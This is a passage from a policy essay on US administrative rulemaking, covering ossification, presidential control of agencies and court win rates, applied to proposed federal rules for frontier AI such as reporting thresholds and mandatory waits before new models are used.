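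Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the theory more broadly in two studies, published in 2009 and 2012, of how many regulations federal agencies had issued over several decades and how quickly. The second study covered 1950 to 1990, when courts greatly increased their demands. If those demands had ossified rulemaking in general, agencies should have issued fewer rules and taken longer over them. The Yackees found that agencies had issued many rules fairly quickly, and thought this disconfirmed the theory.

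Bagley rejects that conclusion, drawing on two other law professors. Richard Pierce objected that the theory had always been about economically significant rules, whereas most of the rules in the count were routine. Wendy Wagner had pointed out that an agency afraid of litigation may issue many weak rules instead of a few strong ones, which would raise the count. Bagley adds that a more complicated world needs more rules, so a steady total could hide a decline.

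Pierce's objection is good, because a department that quickly amends hundreds of minor regulations may still be unable to finish one that limits the training of frontier models. Bagley's point is plausible but is a weaker defense of the theory, because almost any total would be compatible with it. A fairer test would follow only major rules and compare how long they took before and after courts or Congress added a particular step. For now, ossification is unproven for federal rulemaking as a whole but looks real for some large, contested rules, and any serious limit on frontier training would be large and contested.

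### How far the Supreme Court has moved

The clearest recent victory for critics of procedure concerned the National Environmental Policy Act. The act makes agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but it doesn't forbid approval of harmful ones.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board approved it after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval, partly because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling at one end of the route and the extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for five of them held that courts should give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects to study and in how much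 detail. It also held that courts need not cancel a project's approval over a flawed review, unless there is reason to think a better review might have led the agency to refuse. Bagley had argued in 2017 that automatically cancelling defective decisions was wasteful.

*Seven County* is a big change for anyone who builds things, but a much smaller one for anyone who writes rules. It does not relax the duty to answer comments, the issue on which the EPA had lost in *Ohio v. EPA* a year earlier. A data centre that needs a federal permit may benefit directly from the decision, whereas a department defending a training threshold can cite it only by analogy.

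Courts could ease rulemaking without waiting for Congress. In *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, Kovacs (2019) replied that Bagley says what the law should require but not where to find the law that binds agencies now. Kovacs finds that law in the text of the APA. If judges read its phrase "concise general statement" literally, they would remove much of the burden Bagley describes.

### A rule's clock and a model's clock

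Delay does more damage when the technology changes faster than the rules. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre in the several years Congress can take to act. AI progress may also be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

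If the Commerce Department had a complete draft of its reporting rule today, the rule could take effect in 270 days. That total includes White House reviews of the proposal and the final text, each with a nominal limit of 90 days, plus a 30-day comment period and the 60-day wait for major rules. It allows no time for reading the comments or for a lawsuit, and White House reviews have often overrun, a few by years. A developer that released a stronger model every four months would release two during those 270 days, and the department would have proposed its threshold before seeing either.

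| Clock | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait before a new frontier model helps build its successors | 14 days |
| Voluntary federal review before a model goes to trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days, initially |
| The reporting rule on the timetable above | 270 days |
| Average workplace safety standard, 1981 to 2010 | More than 2,500 days |

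Slow rulemaking matters less if the rule contains nothing that goes out of date quickly. A threshold of 10^26 operations may be obsolete within a year, but a duty to report serious accidents will not be. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that an agency should review at least once a year the criteria that determine which developers a law covers. It also wanted any rulemaking power to come with procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against too much discretion.

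### A hearing inside 90 days

The timing problem is sharpest in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law for the most advanced models. The government could block a model's training, release, or use inside the company if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A developer with a much more capable new model would also have to wait before using it to improve later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent each model from building the next without human intervention or understanding.

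He writes that decisions to block a model should follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret judgements. He is therefore not asking for less procedure, though he doesn't say what the process would contain. His company would be subject to these decisions, so it has an obvious interest in this protection, but the request is reasonable regardless.

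Congress could write the basic wait into the statute without giving any developer a hearing, since it would apply to all of them. A decision to lengthen the wait for one company's model, or to stop one training run, would look much more like the individual decisions in *Londoner* and *Mathews*. A 90-day wait could hold a modest hearing:

- **Days 1 to 30:** Outside evaluators test the model. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, as Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported, so a month is roughly what the government already has in mind.
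- **Day 31:** The agency tells the company what worries it and shares the evidence it can.
- **Day 45:** The company replies in writing.
- **Day 50:** An official who did not run the tests hears both sides in private.
- **Day 65:** The agency issues a decision with reasons, which leaves 25 days for an emergency request to a court.

With a 60-day wait the agency could keep the notice and the written reply, but it would have to shorten the testing or leave almost no time for a court. With 14 days there would be room for little more than an exchange of letters. (Anthropic's own 14-day wait needs no hearing, because the company imposed it on itself.)

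The public would get very little from this timetable. A 30-day comment period would have to run during the testing, before there were any results to comment on, and the agency could hardly publish instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. Outsiders could comment earlier, on the standard the agency would apply to every model. The agency could also appoint an advocate to argue for the public in the closed hearing. Feinstein and Walters included a similar role in their experiments, and it was one of the kinds of participation people valued.

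An automatic wait also changes who suffers from delay. Normally a company may carry on until the agency finishes its work, but here the company must wait while the agency deliberates. Delay favors the company again from day 91, so it has a reason to demand more documents and more time. Congress could stop the clock while the agency dealt with such requests. But if the agency could stop the clock at will, it could block a model indefinitely without making a decision that a court could review.

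Some people would welcome the delay a hearing adds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain and assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Lifland wants a longer wait, so on his view a slow hearing that extended it would be a benefit. He also doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. If he is right, a hearing could show that the agency listened and did not act from favouritism, but it might not settle whether the model was dangerous.

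### Speed gained first and lost later

Defenders of procedure can answer that the government already has ways to act fast. The good cause exception covers real emergencies, and export controls are mostly exempt from the APA's steps. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. This makes it hard to argue that procedure leaves Washington unable to act on AI. But emergency powers don't help much with important rules that don't address emergencies, which are the ones Bagley has in mind, and they lack the protections Amodei asks for.

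The other reply is that an agency that skips steps may lose in court and have to start again. How much time it loses depends on what it does next. Suppose full procedure takes 18 months and a shortcut takes one. Over three years, a rule made with full procedure that survives any lawsuit is in force for 18 months, and a shortcut rule that survives is in force for 35. If a court strikes down the shortcut rule during the first 18 months and the agency immediately starts again with full procedure, some version of the rule is in force for 17 months, one fewer than if the agency had used full procedure from the start. But if a court blocks the shortcut rule after one month in force and the agency spends a year on appeals before starting again, the total falls to five months.

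So the shortcut is a bad choice mainly when a court is likely to act early and the agency is likely to keep litigating. An agency can reduce the risk by promptly replacing the shortcut rule with a permanent one, as the EPA did with its steel deadlines. Only a court ruling in the first few weeks would matter to a 90-day hold on a single model. A later ruling could still guide the next case, since courts sometimes decide disputes that end too soon to be fully litigated and are likely to recur.

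A rule's effect also depends on whether companies expect it to last. A developer deciding whether to spend heavily on protecting its model weights from theft will ask whether the rule is likely to exist in three years. Aaron Nielson, another law professor, has argued that procedure can help an agency here by making rules hard to withdraw, which encourages companies to make long-term investments. Bagley thinks such cases are rare, and that an agency wanting the investment would simply require it.

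## The case for relying on presidential control

Bagley thinks comment periods add too little to justify the burden they impose. Supporters of presidential control object more fundamentally that comments were never a good source of authority. Americans elect the president, but not the staff of the Bureau of Industry and Security or the people who send it comments. On this view, an agency's decision is legitimate because its staff answer to the agency's head, who answers to the president, who answers to voters. A comment may contain a useful fact, but it doesn't make the decision more legitimate.

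### From the Clinton White House to the Supreme Court

The best-known modern defence of presidential control came from a Democrat, Elena Kagan, who is now a Supreme Court justice. Her *Presidential Administration* (2001) drew on her time as a domestic policy adviser to President Clinton. President Reagan had made the White House budget office review major regulations, and some scholars on both sides assumed that presidential supervision would always mean less regulation. Clinton, who faced a hostile Congress for most of his time in office, used it to get more regulation, on subjects such as tobacco and guns. He kept the budget office's review, but he also sent agency heads formal directives and announced the results as his own.

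Kagan argued that presidential control made agencies more accountable, because the public could see who was responsible, and more effective, because a president can push officials to act. She also argued that when Congress gives a decision to the head of an executive department, courts should usually assume that the president may direct that official's decision. Congress could specify otherwise, and it could create independent agencies whose heads the president may not fire at will. Kagan described presidential control as operating alongside other influences on agencies, not replacing them.

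The Supreme Court has since gone further than Kagan on the power to fire. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it had held that a president could dismiss the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, because a president needs helpers to carry out the laws and must be able to remove those he can't answer for. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, from dismissal without cause, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a court or a legislature. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it upheld similar protection for a special prosecutor but conceded that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive. It struck down a double layer of protection at an accounting board in 2010 and the protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director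 in 2020.

*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled what was left of *Humphrey's*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, saying that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six justices held that he could. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that when several people share power, nobody can tell which of them deserves the blame. With one president in charge, voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added, citing Kagan's article, that independent agencies don't escape politics, because they come to depend more on Congress. Kagan joined the dissent, which was consistent with her earlier view that independence strengthens Congress but that Congress may choose it.

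Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that the old hope of neutral experts running independent agencies had come to look "quaint" (Pacific Legal Foundation, *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*). Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" (NOTUS, *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*). An essay in The Regulatory Review, *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), accuses Roberts of picking only the historical evidence that suited him.

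Whoever is right about the history, *Slaughter* settles who may run an agency but doesn't change what the agency must do before it acts. A president can get a reporting rule proposed by threatening to fire the commerce secretary, but the threat doesn't cancel the comment period, and skipping it would need a separate justification.

### What an election can settle

The political argument is easiest to see with a threshold like 10^26 operations. Evidence can show roughly how many companies the threshold covers and what reporting would cost them, but how much cost is worth bearing to reduce a small chance of a catastrophe is a value judgement. In a democracy, somebody whom voters can remove should make that judgement. People who send comments to an agency choose themselves and can't be voted out, and Rossi and Stack, who want more participation, agree that commenters are a very unrepresentative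 group. A president also has power over the Commerce, Defense and Energy Departments together, which helps when all of them are involved in AI policy.

This is a good argument for giving the president the final decision, but a weaker one for letting the president decide before hearing from anybody. Feinstein and Walters observe that the Supreme Court's account does not address the possibility that public participation also makes agencies accountable, perhaps more effectively. A president can order a proposal, have the agency read the public comments, and still take the credit or blame for the final rule.

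Elections are also a weak check on specific decisions. Hardly anyone will vote on the basis of a computing threshold. A president in a second term can't run again, so voters can punish only the party. They also can't punish anyone for a decision they don't know the White House made. Clinton often announced regulations himself, which made his role easier to see, whereas a private call from a White House aide to the Commerce Department hides the White House's role.

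Kagan knew that presidents might neglect the statutes that agencies exist to carry out, but thought the safeguards were sufficient. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021), written as President Trump's first term ended, concluded that she had been right about the benefits and wrong about the risks. It argues that White House staff care about the law mainly because a court might use it to stop them, and that only the agency has an institutional commitment to its own statute. This overstates the contrast, because agencies also stretch their statutes. But it identifies a real gap in the theory, which relies on the president being elected even though voters also elected the Congress that wrote the law.

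### Showerheads and "unlawful" rules

On 9 April 2025 President Trump tried the stronger version of the theory on a minor regulation. His executive order *Maintaining Acceptable Water Pressure in Showerheads* (2025) directed the energy secretary to publish a notice rescinding the Energy Department's definition of "showerhead", which was used to limit water flow. "Notice and comment is unnecessary because I am ordering the repeal," he wrote. The department took no comments, although the order's usual clause requiring officials to follow applicable law gave it at least some basis for doing so. *The Fantastical Showerhead Executive Order* (2025), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, described the order as largely symbolic and doubted that it would quite do what the president wanted.

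The reasoning behind the order extends the good cause exception, which lets an agency skip public comment when a court ruling leaves it no choice. The argument is that an official under orders from the president has no choice either, so public comments could not change the result.

The comparison fails because a court ruling leaves the executive branch no choice, whereas a presidential order is itself a choice by the president. Even if Kagan is right that presidents may direct most decisions Congress has given to their secretaries, that only moves the discretion from the secretary to the president. If the comparison held, the president would not have to take comments because the APA doesn't cover presidents, and the department would not have to take them because the president had already decided. A short order could then exempt almost any rule from the APA.

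On the same day, the president signed a memorandum that relied on a different argument, that the law rather than the president left agencies no choice. In the White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, he told agency heads to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without public comment wherever the good cause exception allowed. He argued that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary if the law requires repeal to bring a regulation into line with a Supreme Court ruling. The memorandum listed ten Supreme Court decisions for agencies to apply, including *Ohio v. EPA*, which concerned an unanswered comment.

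The second reason is sound when a court has struck down the rule the agency is repealing. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that the White House wanted agencies to go much further by repealing rules no court had rejected, whenever the agency itself thought one of the ten decisions made them unlawful. *Loper Bright*, another of the ten, doesn't support this, because the Supreme Court left standing its earlier decisions upholding particular regulations. An agency that changes its mind about a statute can often rewrite a rule or repeal only part of it, and commenters may have views on which is better. They may also show that the agency has misread the statute. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must take comments before repealing even a rule it had issued defectively.

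Few agencies have relied on the memorandum's argument so far. Feinstein and Walters suggest that agencies may have held back because they had no legal basis for skipping public comment.

### How judges have responded

No court has ruled on the showerhead order because nobody challenged the repeal. The closest decision is a December 2025 ruling in Massachusetts that the president's directive was not a sufficient explanation for halting wind-energy approvals. The judge also found that the agencies had failed to consider alternatives or the position of people who had relied on the approvals continuing.

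The ruling concerned a failure to give reasons, but Hart-Curran and Kranz think the same logic applies to a failure to seek public comment. They are probably right, because an agency that still has to weigh alternatives evidently still has something to decide. But the government can reply that the APA has a good cause exception to the comment requirement and none to the requirement to give reasons.

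A pending case should test this point. In February 2026 the president issued a proclamation allowing commercial fishing in the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts Marine National Monument, a protected area of the Atlantic. The National Marine Fisheries Service then removed its fishing ban without taking comments, saying it had no discretion. Conservationists sued in May. The government has a better argument here than it had for showerheads, because the Antiquities Act gives the power to create national monuments to the president personally. But lawyers dispute whether a president may loosen a monument's protections.

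Statutes that name the president can also let the White House bypass an agency's procedure. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt plants from certain pollution standards for two years if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires it. No president had used this power before 2025. That July, the EPA delayed new standards for coke ovens, which make fuel for steel mills, because it considered the deadlines infeasible. In October it withdrew the delay after deciding that the plants would not face significant immediate problems. In November the president exempted all the plants anyway, saying that the standards put them in an "impossible position". Environmental groups sued, and the administration argues that courts can barely review such a decision. The exemptions remain in force.

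The government did better in the D.C. Circuit's *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long read a tax privacy law as barring it from giving a taxpayer's address to other agencies that asked only for the address. In April 2025 it agreed to give addresses to immigration officials who made valid requests for criminal investigations. Immigrant groups argued that the IRS had misread the law and had changed its position without explaining why. The court rejected both arguments at a preliminary stage. It found that the law clearly allowed the disclosures and that the agreement was a non-binding policy statement, which courts generally can't review under the APA. It added that under *Loper Bright* a statute has one best reading, and once judges have found it, they have no reason to ask why an agency changed its position.

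That helps an administration that repeals a rule because the statute forbids it, if the court agrees about the statute. It doesn't help an administration whose only reason is the president's order, because the case didn't involve one. The challengers had also conceded that sending the matter back for an explanation would be a "useless formality" if they were wrong about the law. Judge Edwards, writing for the court, said that agencies must still make reasoned decisions where a statute gives them discretion. Reed Shaw argues in *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores* that the duty to explain a change of policy therefore survives, which looks correct on the opinion's own terms.

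Most choices in an AI rule would be discretionary in this sense. A statute might have one best reading on whether the Commerce Department may demand reports from developers, but it is very unlikely to have one on whether the reporting threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

### An AI policy run from the White House

Much federal AI policy already comes from the president, through executive orders and instructions to departments. Someone who accepts the theory will find this reassuring, because the president can act in days and voters know whose policy it is. Statutes also give the president some of the relevant powers, including the Defense Production Act power behind the 2024 reporting proposal, so the argument for presidential direction is stronger for those powers than it was for showerheads. Judges also tend to defer when the government cites national security, as the Pentagon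 did in its dispute with Anthropic.

*Slaughter* limits how Congress could design an AI regulator. Amodei wants an agency able to block dangerous models. Such an agency would exercise executive power, so the president could fire its head at will, perhaps for blocking a favoured company's model or for declining to block a rival's. The Supreme Court left Congress free to create independent bodies that assist Congress, for example by investigating and reporting. Congress could therefore probably protect the head of an institute that tests models and reports the results to Congress, but not the head of an agency that can stop a release.

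The Court also left the question of the Federal Reserve's independence undecided. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided at the same time, it did not let the president fire a Federal Reserve governor who had not had a chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An AI regulator would struggle to claim the same treatment, because the Court tied the Federal Reserve's special position to the early national banks.

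### What the next president can undo

The main difficulty with relying on presidential control is that a new president can revoke the previous one's orders, as President Trump did with President Biden's main AI order in January 2025. Supporters can reply that if voters choose a president who wants less AI regulation, they should get less of it. That reply is fair for pure questions of values, but it is less reassuring to a company deciding whether to invest in a security system that takes three years to build, or to anyone worried about a danger that will outlast the current term.

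FEE's *Water Pressure* (2025) recounts that the Obama administration made the showerhead rule in 2013, the first Trump administration rescinded it, and President Biden reinstated it before the 2025 repeal. The earlier changes went through notice and comment, so full procedure doesn't stop a determined successor from reversing a rule. But notice and comment made each change take months, compared with a week for the 2025 repeal, and gave opponents a record to use in court.

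If courts accepted that a presidential order makes public comment unnecessary, carefully made rules would become almost as easy to revoke as executive orders. A president could spend 18 months on an AI reporting rule and answer every significant comment, and a successor could then have the Commerce Department repeal it in an afternoon. A president who wants an AI policy to last therefore has a selfish reason to reject the theory.

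*Administrative States*, a Texas Law Review article, calls government by presidential direction "potent-yet-fragile". It finds that the legacy of President Obama's initiatives depends almost entirely on the states, which can succeed where federal agencies fail. A president could likewise encourage states to adopt an AI safety standard, since a successor can't repeal a state's law by executive order.

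## How often courts overturn decisions on procedural grounds

Bagley thinks even a careful agency is at risk in court. Defenders of full procedure think a careless one is at much greater risk, and a president who orders an agency to skip public comment is betting that nobody will sue or that judges will allow it. Researchers have counted the government's wins and losses for decades, which helps test these beliefs. But win rates depend heavily on the counting rules, and published figures for the first Trump administration alone range from 5 per cent to more than 30.

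### The usual win rate, and a sudden fall

Federal agencies traditionally won about 70 per cent of the lawsuits against their decisions. Brookings' *Trump’s deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* (October 2018) gives an average of 69 per cent across eleven studies.

The first Trump administration won far less often. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University School of Law, tracked lawsuits over the administration's regulatory changes. As of December 2020, it had counted 28 wins for the administration in 165 challenges, or 17 per cent (Taylor 2020). Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, counted 65 wins in 278 cases, or 23 per cent.

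Davis Noll was the Institute's litigation director and drew on its list, but used different rules. When several courts ruled on the same regulation, the list grouped their decisions together, while the article counted each one. The article also left out independent agencies. The 17 per cent figure was also only a snapshot. The Institute's later notes, as quoted by *Cases & Legislation*, an online collection of legal links, include reversals on appeal and other later changes, and give a record of 57 wins and 188 losses, which is also a 23 per cent win rate.

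Davis Noll tested some common explanations for the low win rate. If inexperienced officials had caused it by rushing, agencies should have improved with practice, but the rate rose to 25 per cent for rules issued up to spring 2019 and then fell back. Judges' hostility to the administration explains more of it. The administration won 16 per cent of decided cases before judges appointed by Democrats and 45 per cent before judges appointed by Republicans. But in earlier studies agencies had won at least 68 per cent of the time before judges from the president's own party, so the administration did unusually badly even before Republican appointees.

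### Missing comments, weak reasons and missing authority

Davis Noll recorded the grounds on which courts ruled, which makes it possible to separate failures of procedure from losses over missing authority.

| Ground | Cases lost | Share of losses in court | Win rate on this ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating or exceeding the statute | 117 | 63% | 30% |
| Inadequate reasons | 78 | 42% | 29% |
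| Missing or inadequate notice and comment | 26 | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because an agency can lose one case on several grounds. (The article gives 30 per cent for inadequate reasons in one place, but only 42 per cent fits its counts.)

Courts ruled against the agencies in about 187 cases, and in 117 of them the agency had also broken or exceeded its statute. Taking comments properly and explaining decisions well could therefore have turned at most about 70 of the losses, or 37 per cent, into wins. Failing to take comments can by itself account for at most 26 losses.

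Procedure therefore plays a smaller role than people who argue about it suggest. For the AI reporting rule, the Commerce Department should probably worry less about whether 30 days is long enough for comments than about whether the Defense Production Act lets it demand quarterly reports from AI developers.

Agencies that skipped comments usually lost when judges reached the issue. The 24 per cent win rate implies about eight wins against 26 losses. It probably overstates the danger a little, because Davis Noll recorded a ground only if it supported the outcome. An agency's win on comments was therefore not counted if it lost the case on its statute. Rules that only delayed earlier rules had the worst record, with a win rate of 6 per cent. Agencies issued many of them in a hurry in 2017, and Brookings notes that the EPA often neither took comments nor gave reasons.

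The cases agencies lost because they gave inadequate reasons offer some support for the idea that a good record protects a rule from the next government. In more than a quarter of them, the agency had failed to deal properly with costs and benefits. The Obama administration had estimated that its limits on natural gas leaks from federal oil and gas sites would bring benefits of $209 million to $403 million a year. To justify a repeal, the Trump administration counted only the climate damage that would occur inside the United States, and a California court rejected the calculation. The EPA had estimated that its limits on smoke from wood heaters would bring net benefits of $3 billion to $7 billion. It later proposed twice to delay the limits but never completed the plan.

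A good record does not guarantee that a rule will survive. Another judge upheld the repeal of a fracking regulation because the record also contained evidence supporting the administration. A Wyoming court later sided with the gas-leak rule's original opponents and struck it down, even though the rule's analysis had earlier prevented its repeal.

After *Loper Bright*, agencies may lose more often over statutory authority. One older study found that agencies won 77 per cent of disputes about statutes when judges deferred to their readings and 39 per cent when judges did not. The gap may overstate the effect of deference, since judges who liked a rule may have been more willing to defer. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) explains that courts still judge an agency's policy reasoning under the older "hard look" approach. Good procedure should therefore help as much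 as before in disputes over an agency's reasons, but agencies can rely less on deference in disputes over their statutes.

### What counts as a loss

Davis Noll counted a case as a loss if the agency withdrew its action after somebody sued. Earlier researchers missed such cases because they worked from published court decisions. Counting withdrawals as losses is defensible, because the challengers got what they wanted, but an agency may withdraw an action for other reasons. In 2020 the EPA ended a policy of lighter enforcement during the pandemic after a lawsuit, and its general counsel said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision. Removing withdrawals raises the administration's win rate only from 23 to 26 per cent, so withdrawals don't explain the gap with earlier presidents.

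Leaving out dismissals matters more for anyone who wants to know whether a decision will last. Like earlier researchers, Davis Noll excluded cases that courts dismissed because the challenger lacked standing, the agency had discretion that judges can't review, or a newer rule had made the case moot. When a court dismisses a case, the decision stays in force even though the court has not found it lawful. The count also omits any interim rule that an agency replaces in time to make the case moot, as the EPA did with its steel deadlines.

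The study also omits ordinary contract disputes and executive orders that take effect by themselves, so its win rates are a poor guide to a decision about one company, such as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

Even people who count the same agency's cases disagree about how often it wins. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* calls the administration's environmental win rate "a moving target" that depends on which suits one includes and how one classifies them. In *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto found that 36 per cent of challenged major EPA rules survived completely. The figure rises to 62 per cent if one gives credit for mixed results, including those where a court sent part of a rule back to the agency to fix but left it in force.

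*New Study Clarifies How Rules from Different Presidents and Agencies Have Fared* (Institute for Policy Integrity, 2024) describes the Institute as a non-partisan think tank that also advocates before courts. The Institute filed briefs in several of the cases on its list, so it is not a neutral source. That is a reason to check its classifications, which Davis Noll at least sets out in detail.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, checked the list. It agreed that courts had blocked many of the administration's actions, but found that relatively few of these were deregulatory actions with large economic savings. Actions that added costs had lost at a higher rate. The comparison is rough because only a fraction of the cases matched rules in the Forum's database of economic effects. It is still a useful correction to tallies that count the delay of a ceiling-fan standard the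 same as the repeal of a climate rule. Many of the biggest rules were still in litigation when the administration left office.

### Most decisions never reach a judge

In October 2018, Brookings counted 19 challenges to the first Trump administration's deregulation that had reached an outcome. The government had won one and had lost or abandoned its position in the other 18, a win rate of 5 per cent. But the administration had by then pursued at least 143 significant deregulatory actions. If all 19 challenges concerned those actions, lawsuits had stopped at most 13 per cent of them.

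Both percentages are correct. The 5 per cent figure is relevant to a lawyer advising an agency already facing a suit. For an official considering a shortcut, the 13 per cent figure is more relevant, though some suits were still undecided.

We cannot tell from either figure how many of the other 124 actions were unlawful. The overall unlawful share was about 13 per cent if all of them were lawful, and about 95 per cent if they were as weak as the challenged ones. The true share is probably much nearer the low end, because lawsuits are expensive and challengers pick the decisions they expect to beat. However, some weak decisions go unchallenged because nobody is injured enough to sue, as happened with the showerhead repeal.

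Agencies also influence which decisions reach the courts. If officials know that courts are strict, they drop their riskiest plans and write the others more carefully, so their win rate may stay at 70 per cent however strict the courts become. A high win rate can therefore mean that judges are lenient or that agencies obey the law. Davis Noll makes this point in response to people who treat the traditional rate as proof that courts hardly restrain agencies.

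Dimenstein and colleagues avoided part of the problem by starting from rules instead of lawsuits. They looked for challenges to all 1,870 major rules that federal agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration, and found that 397 of them, or 21 per cent, had been challenged. Courts had ruled on 320 of the challenged rules. Of those, 49 per cent survived completely, but the figure was only 31 per cent for rules from the first Trump administration. Courts therefore found fault with about 163 rules, or about 9 per cent of all the major rules issued.

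People challenged 18 per cent of the health department's major rules in court, but 76 per cent of the EPA's. A rule that limits the training of frontier AI models would probably be more like the EPA's, since it would impose large costs on a few companies that can afford lawyers. The share of major rules that people challenge has grown, from about 17 per cent under President Clinton to 28 per cent in the first Trump term.

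### The second term

In November 2026 the legal journal Just Security announced that its list of lawsuits against the second Trump administration's policies had passed 1,000 cases. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) describes the cases and both sides' success rates. *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that challengers had obtained relief in 66 per cent of the cases with a ruling.

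The difference between that third and the earlier 23 per cent does not show that the government has improved, because Just Security's list covers executive actions of every kind, not just regulatory policy, and counts a temporary order as a success for the challengers. The government won 51 per cent of cases about the structure of government and its staff, where *Slaughter* has strengthened its legal position. Challengers won 83 per cent of environmental cases, which look more like the ones Davis Noll studied, but there were few of them.

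Here too, the success rate depends on which cases are counted. AlterNet's *Trump keeps losing in court as lawyers 'hold the line' against tyranny* relayed figures from earlier in 2026, when the same list had 670 cases, of which challengers had won 223 and the government 111. Challengers had won two thirds of the cases with a clear winner but only a third of all those filed.

Temporary orders also make it harder to measure how often courts overturn decisions. A judge grants one after deciding, usually within weeks and on an incomplete record, that the challenger will probably win. A later ruling on the full evidence may go the other way. Counts over short periods are even less reliable. Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025) noted 26 losses in 27 district court rulings in May 2025, but that rate did not last.

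The government does better in higher courts, though estimates of how much better vary. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits and found that the administration lost nearly twice as often as it won, but did better on appeal. Above the Law's *How Trump’s True Believer Judges Are Warping the Federal Courts* (2026) reports a study by Court Accountability, a watchdog group, in which the administration won 41 per cent of cases in district courts, 45 per cent in appeals courts and 84 per cent in the Supreme Court. Many of the Supreme Court wins were emergency orders, which let a policy operate while the lawsuit continues. By contrast, Just Security reports that challengers succeeded in 67 per cent of appellate cases.

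These totals mix procedural failures with constitutional and statutory ones. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) gives the best indication of the procedural share. It lists 145 cases in which courts found that the administration had acted arbitrarily and capriciously, or probably had. The first edition, in September 2025, listed 52. Weak reasoning is still a common reason the administration loses, but the list has no separate category for missing comment periods.

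### After a loss

A court that finds a procedural fault usually leaves the agency free to try again. The agency can collect the public comments it skipped, or write the explanation it left out, and then reissue the same policy. But an agency that exceeded its statutory authority may be unable to reissue the policy unless another statute allows it or Congress passes a new one.

In 2018, for example, a court struck down the first Trump administration's delay of the Clean Water Rule, which defined the wetlands and streams that federal law protects, because the agencies had improperly failed to take comments on the full scope of their action. The agencies repealed the rule in October 2019 and published the replacement they wanted in April 2020, with only nine months of the term left. When President Biden took office, opponents were already challenging the replacement in more than ten courts.

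An agency can sometimes delay a rule for years despite losing in court. A 2016 rule required landfills to cut their methane emissions. In May 2017, a day after the deadline for states to submit their plans, the EPA suspended the rule for 90 days. Environmental groups sued, and the EPA withdrew the suspension but did little to implement the rule. States then sued, and a district court set later deadlines. Instead of appealing, the EPA issued a rule extending the deadlines again and asked the court to reopen its judgment. The court refused, but an appeals court overturned the refusal, and the requirements were still on hold when the administration left office in January 2021. A tally of court decisions would show a series of setbacks for the EPA, even though landfill owners had avoided the requirements for more than three years.

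The Federal Highway Administration ended its delay of a rule on measuring greenhouse gases after a lawsuit. Davis Noll's method would count that as a loss for the agency, but the agency then repealed the rule without being sued.

Davis Noll gives these as examples and does not calculate how often agencies recover. The examples also come mostly from deregulation, where the agency benefits from every month that litigation keeps a duty on hold. The same delay hurts a government trying to impose a duty, such as AI reporting, even if it eventually repairs the rule. This supports Bagley's suspicion that procedure favours less regulation, though a few examples can't establish how large the effect is.

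Agencies in Trump's second term also seem to recover often after losing in court. Political Wire's *Trump Finds Ways Around Adverse Court Rulings* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration has repeatedly managed to do what the president wants despite losing an unprecedented number of cases. Not all of these workarounds are lawful repairs. According to EconoTimes, the study by Goodman and colleagues also lists 60 cases involving breaches of court orders.

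### The chance that a decision survives

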